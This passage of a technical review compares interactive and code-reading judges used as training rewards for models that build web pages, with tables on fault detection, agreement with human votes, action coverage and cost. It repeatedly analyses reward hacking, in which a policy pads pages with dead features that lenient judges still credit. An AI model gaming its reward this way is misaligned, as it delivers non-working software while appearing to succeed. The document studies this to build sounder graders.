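Interactive judges also differ in how many faults they catch, and this affects what a policy learns. *WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) trained copies of one 8-billion-parameter model with different rewards but the same starting point, prompts and training budget. One reward came from an agent that used the website. Others came from test scripts that a language model wrote for each website and a browser then ran.

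The paper's own grader is an improved version of the script method. It reads the user's request and lists the required interactions before it looks at the website. For deletion on the to-do page, it might plan to add two tasks, click "delete" beside one, and check that only that task disappears and that it stays gone after a reload. A missing required feature, such as the delete button, fails the check, and the policy can't raise this part of its reward by adding features that nobody requested.

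To improve the grader, Chen and colleagues built 100 working applications and made 778 altered copies, each with one fault. They ran the grader on some of these applications and sorted its errors by cause, such as a missing test step or a button the script failed to find. They tried corrections and kept those that improved its results on other applications without making any correct verdict wrong. They froze the grader before reinforcement learning began, so it could not change along with the policy.

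The reward combines the share of required interactions that pass, *I*, with an appearance score *A* from 0 to 5:

$$R = 0.7 \times 5I + 0.3A.$$

Suppose the to-do page has three equally important interactions and only deletion fails. Fixing deletion raises *I* from 2/3 to 1 and adds about 1.17 to the reward, while raising the page's appearance score from 4.5 to the maximum of 5 adds 0.15.

That calculation assumes a grader that makes no mistakes. In the earlier model of padding, a judge always credited a working feature and credited a dead one with probability *q*. If the judge accepts working features with probability *s* and catches dead ones with probability *c*, then *q* is 1 − *c*, and the expected reward for making a feature work becomes

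$$(s + c - 1)\,w.$$

Chen and colleagues measured both rates on held-out applications. The table uses their figures to estimate *s* + *c* − 1 for each grader and shows how well the trained policies did on WebGen-Bench. All three rewards also included the appearance score. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's success rate was 33.6%.

| Grader | Faults caught | Working pages accepted | Estimated *s* + *c* − 1 | Functional success after training |
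|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that uses the site | 60% | 80% | 0.40 | 42.7% |
| Original test scripts | 65% | 80% | 0.45 | 44.1% |
| Improved test scripts | 85% | 95% | 0.80 | 52.0% |

By this estimate, the improved grader rewards a working feature about twice as much as the agent does. The policy trained on the improved grader also gained roughly twice as much over the starting point as the one trained on the agent. The estimate is rough because it counts inconclusive checks as missed faults, although the training reward leaves them out, and because the acceptance rate comes from only 20 working pages.

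The improvement also held on a second benchmark with fixed browser tests, where the pass rate was 39.9% with the improved scripts and 33.5% with the original ones. This makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to satisfy one grader. Adding the appearance score to the agent's reward raised the appearance rating on WebGen-Bench from 3.15 to 3.43 but lowered the pass rate on the fixed tests from 33.9% to 29.3%.

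Chen and colleagues' results show that two rewards based on running the page can produce quite different policies. They can't show whether running a page prevents padding, because none of these rewards was purely static and the comparison covered function and appearance, not code length.

Wang and colleagues found something similar when they changed only the model behind their interactive judge. Accuracy on WebGen-Bench rose from 48.8% to 56.9% with GPT-5.6 Terra and to 59.0% with Qwen3.8-27B, but only to 49.2% with the weaker Qwen3.6-27B. After training with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, the policy's games improved in functionality from 56.1 to 62.4, but their aesthetics score fell from 81.5 to 75.4.

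## Comparisons of judges with human verdicts

A policy can gain more from features that don't work if its judge credits them more often. Researchers measure how often a judge does this by comparing its verdicts with those of people who have used the same pages. These comparisons also test whether running a page makes a judge more accurate. An early comparison, from October 2025, suggested that it did not.

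### Choosing the better of two websites

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started from votes on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard where users compare two websites built for the same request. These votes were an unreliable standard. Two experts who judged 100 of the pairs again agreed with each other 65% of the time and with the original voter 53% of the time.

The researchers therefore had a language model write a checklist for each request, averaging about 30 yes-or-no items. Agreement between annotators then rose to about 90%. Two annotators used these checklists as they tried out the websites and labelled 654 pairs, including 109 ties. Their guidelines generally put working functions ahead of looks, which should have favoured an interactive judge.

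The interactive judge was UI-TARS-1.5, an agent trained to operate a computer from screenshots. It worked through the checklist without seeing the source code, with at most five steps for a simple interaction and 15 for a complex one. The static judges read the code, and those that accept images could also see a screenshot of the opening view.

| Judge | How it graded | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, pairs without a tie |
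|---|---|---|---|
| People | Both pages together | 84.6% | |
| GPT-4.1, static | Both pages together, five-point scales | 70.3% | 83.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, static | One page at a time, five-point scales | 63.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1, static | One page at a time, checklist | 65.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, static | One page at a time, checklist | 66.3% | 75.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, interactive | One page at a time, checklist | 60.6% | 70.8% |

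The best static judge's rate of agreement with human verdicts was almost ten points higher than the agent's, but its task was easier because it saw both pages together. The agent graded each page alone, and a program compared the two scores. Static judges also did worse when they graded pages alone, with agreement rates of 45% to 64% on five-point scales. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better with the agent's checklists, so the gap is about four to six points when the static judges and the agent grade in the same way.

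The scoring formula also gave the agent little credit for its main strength, testing interactive behaviour. Only a third of the score came from such behaviour, while half came from checklist items about visible elements, such as whether a form or heading was present. On untied pairs in the design category, the agent agreed with the labels 70.1% of the time, compared with 79.9% for GPT-4.1 with the checklist. In the category that includes simulations and digital tools, the agent led 76.0% to 71.3%, but with 167 pairs this lead could be due to chance.

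Ties account for much of the disagreement between static judges and people. GPT-4.1's two agreement rates in the pairwise test correspond to 460 correct verdicts on all 654 pairs and 455 on the 545 untied pairs, so it matched only five of the 109 pairs that the annotators considered equal. The other 104 made up more than half of its 194 errors. The tie rule was strict, requiring the two total scores, each the sum of 13 ratings, to differ by no more than one point.

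Li and colleagues then withheld either the code or the screenshot from five of the static judges. In pairwise grading, agreement fell by 3.7 to 10.7 points without the code and by 0.3 to 2.6 points without the screenshot. GPT-4.1's agreement fell from 70.3% to 60.6% without the code and to 69.6% without the screenshot.

Hiding the code from a static judge to stop it from rewarding padding may therefore make it a good deal less accurate. But the screenshot included only the opening view, so the test can't show whether a judge would still need the code if it had a recording of the page in use.

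### Checking one feature at a time

Li and colleagues also built a test of single features, which gives a direct estimate of *q*, the chance that a judge credits a dead feature. A preference between two websites doesn't estimate *q* directly because it combines many small judgments. The test contains 502 tasks on 105 web pages. Each task pairs an action with an expected result, such as clicking the "Market" tab and seeing a list of cryptocurrencies. Annotators tried every task and found that 279 worked and 223 did not.

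The researchers reported each judge's precision, the share of credited tasks that work, and recall, the share of working tasks that the judge credits. GPT-4.1, reading only the code, had a precision of 72.1% and a recall of 90.0%, while the agent had a precision of 82.4% and a recall of 70.3%. Both had an overall accuracy of 75.1%, but GPT-4.1 credited more broken tasks and the agent rejected more working ones.

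With *P* for precision, *R* for recall and π for the share of tasks that work, the rate of false credit is

$$q = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot R\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

GPT-4.1's recall of 90.0% means it credited about 251 of the 279 working tasks. Those made up 72.1% of the tasks it credited, so it credited about 348 in total, including about 97 of the 223 broken tasks. This gives a *q* of about 44%. The same calculation for the agent gives about 42 broken tasks, or 19%.

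| Judge | Working tasks credited | Broken tasks credited (*q*) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, reads code | 93.5% | 51% | 42 points |
| GPT-4.1, reads code | 90.0% | 44% | 46 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5, uses the page | 70.3% | 19% | 52 points |

In the *kqw* model of padding, with each feature worth 0.04, five dead features would raise the expected reward by 0.087 under GPT-4.1 and by 0.038 under the agent. Clicking therefore cuts the reward for padding by more than half. However, the agent also misses more working features than GPT-4.1 does, so five working features would earn 0.14 under the agent and 0.18 under GPT-4.1.

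These two effects nearly cancel out in the reward for turning a dead feature into a working one. That reward, which is proportional to the last column of the table, is only about a tenth higher under the agent than under GPT-4.1. The more important difference is that a dead feature earns 48% as much as a working one under GPT-4.1 but 27% as much under the agent.

This also makes a length penalty safer. If the penalty were just large enough to cancel the gain from padding, working features would still be worth adding at up to 3.7 times as many lines as dead ones. Under GPT-4.1, the limit would be 2.1 times.

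The agent's misses may also distort training. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, it failed to find a "regenerate" button on the screen and reported that the task was impossible. If an agent regularly misses small or unusual controls, training on its verdicts could teach a policy to avoid them, much as Wang and colleagues' policy learned to make plainer pages.

The estimates of *q* are averages over several kinds of fault. In about 36% of the broken tasks, a control was present but did nothing, like the dead delete button on the to-do page. In another 31%, the element was missing, which should be easier to notice in the code. A code reader's *q* for dead buttons alone could therefore be higher than 44%. Each question also named one action and its expected result, so the judge knew where to look. A judge working through a long checklist might be less careful.

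Some mistakes were unrelated to running the page. One checklist required a row of rating stars labelled "Demonstration", but the page labelled the row "Presentation". The instructions required judges to accept equivalent features, and the human annotator did, but the static judge and the agent marked the row as missing.

Li and colleagues combined the two kinds of judge by crediting an interactive item if either judge credited it. Agreement on website pairs rose from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3, a gain of about eight pairs each. This rule would be a poor choice for a training reward because it credits a dead feature whenever either judge does. At the rates in the single-feature test, *q* would be at least 44%, the rate for GPT-4.1 alone. Requiring both judges to credit an item would keep *q* at or below 19%, but it would reject even more working features.

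### A year later, with users' votes

The agent in *WebDevJudge* is now old and was not given the code. Chi and colleagues tested newer judges and gave the interactive ones the same inputs as the static ones plus an interaction trace, so their test measures what interaction adds to a static judge.

The researchers measured the judges against 6,858 votes from July 2026 on Code Arena, where users compare two websites built by anonymous models. They kept only votes that weren't ties, where both websites had built successfully and the user had spent between one and ten minutes trying them out. The median time was about three minutes.

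As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the voters 65.6% of the time from code alone, 67.6% with a full-page screenshot added, and 69.1% with a closed-loop agent's trace as well. The screenshot, which a static judge can also use, added 2.0 points, and the trace added 1.5 points, or about 100 votes.

GPT 5.6 Luna's agreement rate showed no statistically significant difference between any of the forms of evidence. Chi and colleagues suggest that this model is optimised for code and makes poor use of images, since it did well when given only code and slightly worse with even one screenshot.

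The benefit also depended on the kind of website. Chi and colleagues tested code and screenshot with and without a closed-loop trace in seven categories of website, for both judges and for two versions of a trained reward model. Of the 28 comparisons, 14 showed a significant gain from the trace, one a significant loss, and 13 no clear difference. If the trace had made no difference, chance would have produced about one or two significant results.

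Average gains were largest for simulations (2.8 points) and games (1.7 points), where much of the quality depends on how things move. Simulations gained significantly in all four cases, which must include GPT 5.6 Luna.

Single users are much harder to predict than experts who follow a checklist. Agreement of around 70% with users is therefore not necessarily worse than the 83.5% agreement with such experts that GPT-4.1 reached on untied pairs a year earlier. When Li and colleagues' two experts rejudged WebDev Arena pairs, they matched the original vote in only 77.4% of the untied cases. If roughly the same limit applies to Code Arena, a judge at 69% could improve by perhaps eight points. The limit may be higher there, because Chi and colleagues removed hasty votes.

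### What a trained reward model gains from a trace

Chi and colleagues also tested their trained reward models on the same 6,858 votes and report two sets of results. In one, agreement rises from 68.2% to 70.2% when the model receives traces. In the other, agreement is 69.7% with the full source code and 70.8% for the best trained model. The two sets may differ because some models received all of the code and others only the main file. The gain is between one and two points in both sets.

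A reward model trained on traces without code reached 69.0% accuracy, less than a point below the one trained on the full code. This result supports withholding the code from the reward model, as in the earlier training run. A developer can remove the code, which is where padding is added, with little loss of accuracy if the judge gets a recorded trace instead.

In a separate set of experiments on games, Chi and colleagues trained ten copies of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on each kind of evidence and tested them on 3,327 votes.

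| Evidence | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|
| One screenshot | about 65% |
| Code | 68.6% |
| Trace without code | 69.3% |
| Code and one screenshot | 69.3% |
| Code and trace | 70.2% |

Judges given code do better than judges given a single screenshot, as in *WebDevJudge*, but no better than judges given a trace. The earlier result therefore seems to reflect how little one screenshot contains. Increasing the resolution didn't help, as the screenshot models stayed close to 65% at every setting tested.

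The images were the useful part of the trace. Adding the agent's actions and written reasoning to the code, without the images, raised agreement by only 0.03 points. A few frames provided much of the benefit. Models agreed with voters 64.4% of the time when they saw only the first frame of a recording, 67.8% with four frames, and 69.3% with all 26.

A judge can predict human votes fairly well from four frames of a game in motion. This is weaker evidence that it can detect broken features, as a reward is supposed to, because four frames cannot show whether most of the controls work. A page with one broken secondary button may also still win the vote, so a reward model trained on votes may not learn to penalize the fault.

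### Checking requirements in games

To test fault-finding more directly, Chi and colleagues collected a second dataset from conversations in which users built games with an agent. When a user complained, for example that the player fell through platforms, the corresponding requirement counted as broken for that version of the game. If the user later confirmed a repair or stopped mentioning the problem, the same requirement could count as working for the later version. After human checks, the dataset had 323 broken and 89 working requirements across 222 versions.

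The judges labeled each requirement as working, broken or unverifiable. The static judge was an agent that could inspect the code, and the interactive judge could also play the game. The table shows their results with GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test. The last column applies the rates for each class to all 412 requirements.

| Judge | Broken requirements recognised | Working requirements recognised | Average of the two | All requirements |
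|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 63.0% | 91.0% | 77.0% | about 69% |
| Code and interaction | 71.1% | 92.1% | 81.6% | about 76% |

Chi and colleagues' main figures, 77.0% without interaction and 81.6% with it, are averages of the judge's results on working and broken requirements. Nearly all of the improvement came from the broken requirements. Interaction helped the judge recognise about 26 more of them, but only one more working requirement.

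The code-only judge failed to recognise 37% of the broken requirements, and the interactive judge 29%. These are upper limits for *q*, because the judges may have labelled some of the missed faults "unverifiable" instead of "working". The code-only judge's 37% is not far below the 44% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, although the tasks differ and the judge's model is much newer, so finding faults by reading code evidently remains difficult.

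In this test, interaction did not noticeably increase the number of working features the judge missed. Unlike UI-TARS-1.5, the interactive judge could fall back on the code when it had trouble operating the game, and it was also a more capable model. However, the test included only 89 working requirements, too few to reliably detect a difference of several points.

The choice of requirements probably favoured interactive judges. Every broken requirement came from something a user noticed while playing, so the dataset contains few faults that are easier to see in the code, such as a calculation that goes wrong only with unusual input.

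GPT 5.6 Luna gained nothing from traces when it predicted votes, but it did gain from interaction in this test. When it could play the game, it recognised 65.2% of the broken requirements, slightly more than the much stronger GPT 5.6 Sol did from the code alone. One possible reason interaction helped is that a specific question narrows what the model has to look for. Another is that the same agent played and judged, so it could choose its next action to check something it was unsure about, whereas it received a finished recording when it predicted votes.

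The judges' performance also depended partly on the checklist. When Chi and colleagues asked the judges to find what was broken without giving them the requirements, both the static and the interactive judge struggled. A judge can't determine which behaviour the user cares about just by clicking.

### Why a good ranking can hide poor verdicts

Developers often check whether a judge ranks models in the same order as people do. *The Verification Horizon* reports the rank correlation between its static checklist judge and people for eight models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical. The paper also reports battle agreement, based on 15,698 battles that each compared two models' pages for the same task.

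| Judge model and prompt | Rank correlation with people | Agreement on single battles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, default | 0.81 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, strict | 0.81 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, default | 0.905 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, strict | 0.905 | 36.1% |

A second correlation measure in the same results, based on how many pairs of models the judge and people put in the same order, implies that Qwen3.7-Plus matched people on 24 of the 28 pairs and Qwen3.6-Max on 25. On individual battles, however, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, and Qwen3.6-Max agreed less often than Qwen3.7-Plus.

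Ties must account for some of the low agreement, since random guessing between only two verdicts would give 50%, although *The Verification Horizon* does not explain how it counts them. Scores averaged over about 26 checklist items will seldom be exactly equal. If people often called a tie and the judge almost never did, agreement would be low even where the judge's choices were reasonable. GPT-4.1 had the same difficulty with ties in *WebDevJudge*. The low figures therefore do not mean that the judges chose the worse page in most battles. Still, agreement on a third of the verdicts is about what random guessing among "first page", "second page" and "tie" would produce.

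Both columns can be true because random errors tend to cancel out over many tasks. Suppose a judge has only a 55% chance of picking the better model's page on each task, and its errors are independent. Over the 671 tasks in this evaluation, it would have a more than 99% chance of favouring the better model on most tasks.

This protection is much weaker in training. Training compares pages that one policy wrote for the same request, which are usually closer in quality than pages by eight different models, and each wrong verdict pushes the policy in the wrong direction. A judge's agreement with humans on single battles is therefore a better indicator of its value as a reward than its ranking of models.

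Random errors partly cancel out over many updates, so they mainly slow learning. Systematic errors don't cancel out, and a ranking can hide them too. For example, if better models also write more code, a judge that simply prefers the page with more code will rank models much as humans do. Used as a reward, the same judge would train the policy to pad its pages. Agreement on individual battles can't distinguish random from systematic errors either, so a developer would also have to check whether the wrong verdicts tend to favour longer pages.

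The Qwen Team measured human agreement in this way for its static judge but not for its interactive one. The evidence for the interactive judge comes mainly from the training results. Measuring its agreement with humans too would show whether it is better at choosing between pages or just harder to exploit.

### Interactive judges checked against experts

The judge in *GLM-5* has one of the highest reported rates of agreement with humans. It is a closed-loop agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the source code and uses the page. Human experts scored 130 items independently, and the judge gave the same verdict on 94% of them. Its ranking of eight models correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.857.

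That correlation lies between the two values for the Qwen Team's static judge. With eight models, moving one or two by a few places can produce differences this large, so the rankings are no reason to prefer either kind of judge.

The 94% is more informative, but the report does not divide the roughly eight disagreements among the 130 items into false passes and false failures. The pass rates for GLM-5's own projects suggest that about three quarters of the items worked, which would leave only about 31 broken. In that case, *q* would be about 26% if all eight disagreements were false passes and about 13% if only half were.

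The way the team built the benchmark may also have raised the agreement rate. Experts revised the checklists over several rounds to remove ambiguous items. The team then compared the judge's verdicts with expert verdicts, and re-examined and corrected the benchmark data wherever they disagreed. This is a sensible way to improve a benchmark, but the judge may agree with people less often on new requests whose checklists have not gone through the same process.

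*You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced AppEvalPilot, which writes test cases for an application and has an agent carry them out. Its developers compared its verdicts with human assessments of functional requirements. Li and colleagues modelled their agent's planning, execution and summary stages on AppEvalPilot. A vague checklist item or a missed click can spoil the final comparison even if the basic approach is sound, so their agent's weaker results on website pairs are evidence about the whole process.

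Interactive judges seem to agree with people more on function than on appearance. Most disagreements in *GLM-5* concerned subjective criteria of visual quality. Wu and colleagues describe their agent's agreement with human annotators as moderate to substantial. Agreement was higher on whether a feature worked than on which of two sites was easier to use. Tools for cropping and comparing images improved agreement on design tasks by only 1.7%. People disagree more with each other on subjective questions, so part of this gap would remain even if the judge operated every page perfectly.

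## Measurements of action coverage, run time and repeatability

An interactive judge can catch the dead delete button only if it tests deletion. Testing more of a page usually takes more time and money, and a judge may score the same page differently on a second run.

### Three kinds of action coverage

Action coverage is the share of a page that the judge's actions exercise:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of things exercised}}{\text{number of things to exercise}}.$$

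Action coverage can be measured over controls, states or checklist items. A run covers a control when it clicks or types into that control, and a state when the application reaches that state. It covers a checklist item when its actions create the conditions in which the item could fail.

Software testers often describe an application as a graph of states connected by actions. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a related graph in a benchmark of 193 website-building tasks. Each point in the graph is a small test that puts the site in a certain state and then checks something there, and the links show which tests depend on earlier ones. The benchmark divides the graph into workflows that together cover every point. A full website with its own server and database has an average of 28 test cases.

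The three measures can give very different results for the same run. Suppose the to-do page opens with one unfinished example task. The page has 20 controls: the text field, "Add", a tick box, "delete" and 16 colour-theme buttons. The list can be in four states: empty, all unfinished, all finished or mixed. The checklist has four items: adding a task, ticking one off, deleting only the chosen task, and keeping the list after a reload. The table counts each kind of control once and assumes that the delete button does nothing.

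| Run | Controls | States | Checklist items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks every control once, leaving the text field empty | 20 of 20 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Opens the page with four different saved lists | 0 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Adds a task, ticks it off, clicks its "delete" button and reloads the page | 4 of 20 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Clicking every control shows that "delete" does nothing. But with only one task in the list, the same run would miss a button that deletes the whole list instead of one task. Opening the saved lists shows every state but doesn't test any behaviour.

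The dead button also makes the empty list unreachable by clicking. The number of states therefore has to come from the specification, because a count from the page would miss the states that its faults block.

For a training reward, checklist coverage is the most useful of the three. It is close to *p*, the chance that an interactive judge tries a given feature in the earlier model of padding. Control coverage is easier to measure, but a judge that aimed for it would spend most of its actions on the 16 colour buttons.

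Wang and colleagues' records of successful actions also give a rough measure of code coverage, which was about 23% on the trained policy's pages. This is a low estimate because it leaves out style rules and failed actions.

Failed actions used up many of the judge's few turns. On the original model's pages, 48.0% of actions succeeded, compared with 67.4% after training. An agent that used all eight turns would average about four successful actions per page before training and five after. A failed action can still be informative, since the judge needs to see that clicking the dead delete button fails.

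### When an early failure hides later steps

A fixed script can lose coverage because of one early fault. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs web pages by replaying a reference sequence of actions in a browser. The agent looks for the right target for each action on the generated page, and once an action fails, it skips the rest. The interaction score is the fraction of all steps that succeed, so skipped steps count as failures.

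In the earlier six-step plan for the to-do page, the replay stops at step 2 if the page ignores Enter, and the score is 1/6, or 17%. If only deletion, the last step, is broken, the score is 5/6, or 83%. The score therefore depends on where a fault occurs in the script as well as on how serious it is.

Longer scripts make this worse. If each of *N* steps works with probability *a*, independently of the others, the average score is

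$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a^i.$$

When *a* is 0.9, action coverage averages 70% for a six-step script and 40% for a 20-step script, even though 90% of the steps would work if the agent tried them.

Guo and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that real users can't reach later steps once an earlier one breaks. That is true of a checkout page behind a broken shopping cart, but less so of the to-do page, where a user who finds that Enter does nothing can click "Add". The rule would also hide improvements during training. While Enter is broken, a page scores 17% whether or not its delete button works, so the policy would get no extra reward for fixing deletion.

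Guo and colleagues use the score for the less demanding task of deciding which version of a page to keep between repairs. When they removed this selection, the function score fell from 46.9 to 44.5 on IWR-Bench, a benchmark of 113 pages to reconstruct from videos. When they also stopped giving the repair model feedback from the browser, the appearance score fell by a further 3.7 points but the function score by only 0.5. The skipped steps may partly explain the small drop in function, because the feedback can't describe faults that come after the first failure.

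He and colleagues reduce the problem by putting tests of different functions in separate workflows. They keep tests of the same page or function together to avoid repeating the setup. On the to-do page, separate tests of adding, ticking and deleting would take two, three and five steps, ten in total instead of six. Splitting helps only if the later tests can get past the broken step, for example by starting from a saved list or having an agent click "Add" when Enter fails.

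### Changes that a screenshot does not show

A judge can test a checklist item and still reach the wrong verdict if the result is not visible. For example, the to-do page described earlier removes a task from the screen but not from the browser's storage.

*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on desktop computers. Its judge decides whether another agent has completed a task, such as changing a setting in the VLC media player. A screenshot shows the player's current appearance but not whether the new setting was saved, so the judge reads the stored value from the configuration file.

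Screenshots can also make a success look like a failure. In another example, an agent changed a spreadsheet with a command, but the open window did not refresh. A judge that saw only the old values on screen decided that the task had failed, while the interactive judge read the file and found the correct values.

The interactive judge first lists the conditions that a completed task should meet. It then checks each one with tools that read files and settings, inspect documents or operate the interface. A condition counts as met only if the judge finds explicit evidence for it. Shi and colleagues compared this method with judging from the first and last screenshots, using the same three models for both.

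| Model | Accuracy, screenshots | Accuracy, interactive | Tokens, screenshots | Tokens, interactive (median) | Tokens, interactive (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 86.9% | 3,050 | 14,900 | 59,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 85.4% | 3,110 | 23,800 | 120,000 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 78.8% | 85.0% | 2,980 | 25,900 | about 139,100 |

Accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points, while the average number of tokens rose by a factor of 20 to 47. A typical case used far fewer tokens than the average, because a few very long checks raised it. Only 40 of the 321 attempts at desktop tasks in the test were of a kind that a judge can usually assess from the screen, so the gain on ordinary web pages could be smaller.

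When the judge could click in the interface but had no list of conditions or other tools, both GPT models improved, but Qwen3.6 recognised far fewer of the successful attempts. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may not find the evidence and so conclude that the task failed. UI-TARS-1.5 made a similar mistake in *WebDevJudge* when it could not find a "regenerate" button.

The experiment also shows that what is being judged may change. The researchers replayed the recorded attempts before each evaluation, and a script checked the final state afterwards. The script counted 171 successes for each of four older judges that used only screenshots, but 152 for the interactive judge with GPT-5.5. The researchers had already removed six attempts that gave unstable results in three replays.

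Shi and colleagues list several possible causes, including network delays, imperfect replays and the judge's own actions. A judge of web pages could also change what it is about to check. For example, if it deletes every task before reloading the to-do page, it can no longer tell whether the page saves tasks.

### What better traces add

Chi and colleagues measured the value of better interaction by training reward models on three kinds of traces and testing each model on all three. The models had no access to the source code. The table shows how often the models' choices matched the users' votes on pairs of websites.

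| Traces used in training | Tested on random interaction | Tested on one-pass plans | Tested on closed-loop agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random interaction | 67.95% | 68.05% | 68.85% |
| One-pass plans | 67.72% | 69.03% | 68.67% |
| Closed-loop agents | 67.29% | 68.39% | 70.07% |

When the training and test traces matched, agreement rose from 67.95% with random interaction to 69.03% with one-pass plans and 70.07% with closed-loop agents. The total gain of 2.1 points is about 145 of 6,858 votes.

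These results are exploratory, and each row reports one selected model. In the main experiments, reward models trained on closed-loop traces without code averaged 69.0% over five training runs, about one percentage point below the model in the table. Differences between training runs could therefore explain much of the gap.

Matching the training traces to the traces being judged also matters. The model trained on closed-loop traces did worst of all when it judged random ones, so a developer who can use only random interaction while training a policy should probably train the reward model on random traces too.

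A closed loop helped more on games. Replacing random test traces with closed-loop ones raised agreement there by 2.4 points for the model trained on random interaction and by about 5 points for the other two models.

Lengthening the traces had diminishing returns. In the separate experiments on games, the first three extra frames each added more than a point, and the other 22 each added less than 0.1 point.

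Sharper images also had a modest effect. With all 26 frames, raising the limit on image tokens from 1,664 to 12,480 per trace increased agreement from 68.3% to 69.3%. Four sharp frames used at most 1,920 tokens and gave 67.8%, so many coarse frames were at least as good as a few sharp ones for about the same number of tokens.

Images also leave less room for code in the input. The main reward models could read up to 32,768 tokens per website. With the full source code and a screenshot, 13% of inputs reached that limit, and adding a closed-loop trace raised the share to 60%. Because the program keeps images whole, a long trace can cause some of the code to be cut.

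The agent that records the trace also matters. Chi and colleagues took reward models trained on code and recordings by GPT 5.4 Mini and gave them recordings of the same games by a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-27B.

| Size of reward model | Code only | Code and GPT 5.4 Mini's recordings | Code and Qwen3.5-27B's recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.8% | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| 9 billion | 68.6% | 70.2% | 67.4% |
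| 27 billion | 69.8% | 71.4% | 68.7% |

The weaker agent's recordings lowered agreement by about 3 points, which left every reward model slightly below a model of the same size trained on code alone. Part of the drop may come from the change of agent, since the reward models were trained on GPT 5.4 Mini's recordings. Training reward models on the weaker agent's recordings would show how large that part is.

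In the table, a 9-billion-parameter model given good recordings also did about as well as a model three times its size given only code. The smaller model isn't necessarily cheaper to use, because it still needs an agent to make the recordings.

### Model calls per training update

The cost of interaction grows quickly in reinforcement learning because the judge has to run every page that the policy writes. In Chi and colleagues' training run, that meant 3,072 websites per batch. If each website gets up to 30 actions, as in their main comparison of judges, a closed-loop agent needs up to

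$$3{,}072 \times 30 = 92{,}160$$

model calls per batch just to choose the actions. A one-pass plan needs one call per website, and random interaction needs none.

| Training run | Pages per update | Actions per page | Calls for a closed loop | Calls for one-pass plans | Calls for random interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | 3,072 | Up to 30 | Up to 92,160 | 3,072 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 80 | Up to 8 | Up to 640 | 80 | 0 |

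A closed loop could have needed 3.2 million calls over Chi and colleagues' 35 updates. They used random interaction instead, and one computing node was enough for the reward model and all the browsers, while the policy used 24 nodes with eight GPUs each.

Wang and colleagues could use a closed loop because their batches were much smaller. Their agent made at most 640 calls per update to choose actions, about 1/144 of the number that Chi and colleagues would have needed.

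Counting only these calls overstates the relative cost of a closed loop, because a model also has to score what happened. Wang and colleagues report an average cost of $0.34 per page with GPT-5.6 Terra: $0.15 for choosing the actions, about $0.15 for scoring them individually, and $0.04 for the overall verdict. Even if choosing the actions had been free, the total would have fallen by less than half. A reward model that scores the whole trace at once, as in Chi and colleagues' run, avoids most of the scoring calls.

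Each update cost about $27, and the full run of 40 updates cost about $1,075. At the same price per page, a batch of 3,072 pages would cost about $1,030, and 35 such batches would cost about $36,000. These costs would be higher with 30 actions per page.

### Scoring earlier actions while the agent continues

Wang and colleagues save time by scoring actions while the agent is still using the page. After each action, the program queues a record of the action with screenshots from before and after it. Another model scores the queued actions while the agent chooses its next action without waiting for a score. When the agent has finished and the queue is empty, a third step combines the scores into a verdict on the page.

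If choosing an action takes *a* seconds, scoring it takes *b* seconds and the agent takes *N* actions, the times are

$$T_{\text{one at a time}} = N(a+b), \qquad T_{\text{overlapped}} = N\max(a,b) + \min(a,b).$$

Suppose choosing an action takes eight seconds and scoring it takes six. Eight actions would then take 112 seconds if the judge scored each action before choosing the next, and 70 seconds if it scored each action while choosing the next. These totals exclude the browser's own time and the final verdict.

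The queue shortens the wait without reducing the number of calls, so it helps less when the model's provider limits how many requests a customer can send. Wang and colleagues could send 50 per minute. If every page used all eight turns, one update would need 1,360 requests: 640 to choose actions, 640 to score them and 80 for the final verdicts. Sending them would take at least 27 minutes, even with the queue. The measured time was about 40 minutes.

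They suggest a second kind of overlap, in which the policy generates its next batch while the judge grades the last one. The policy would then be trained on pages generated by a slightly older version of itself. They leave this for future work.

They also save money by giving the scoring model fewer screenshots during training. The browser program can take extra screenshots while the agent holds down a key or button, but the model receives only those from before and after the action, so it can miss a brief fault in between, such as a flicker or a jerky movement.

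### Published run times and prices

Few published figures show how long it takes to grade one page. Bian and colleagues report that AppEvalPilot, the testing agent that influenced the one in *WebDevJudge*, takes 9 minutes per application, compared with 13.5 minutes for Browser-Use, another browser agent.

Wang and colleagues' agent graded 80 pages in 40 minutes, with six workers running in parallel, so each page took about three minutes of one worker's time. This is close to the median time that users in Chi and colleagues' data spent trying out a pair of websites. The agent's time is not directly comparable with AppEvalPilot's, because AppEvalPilot writes and runs a set of test cases for a whole application, while Wang and colleagues' agent stops after eight turns.

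Other researchers mention the cost without putting a number on it. Chi et al. call it one of the biggest bottlenecks and mostly used GPT 5.6 Luna to operate the websites because of its price. He et al. write that realistic evaluation costs more than metrics based only on code. *The Verification Horizon* gives no price or run time for its interactive judge, so the savings from the judge's one-pass plan cannot be calculated.

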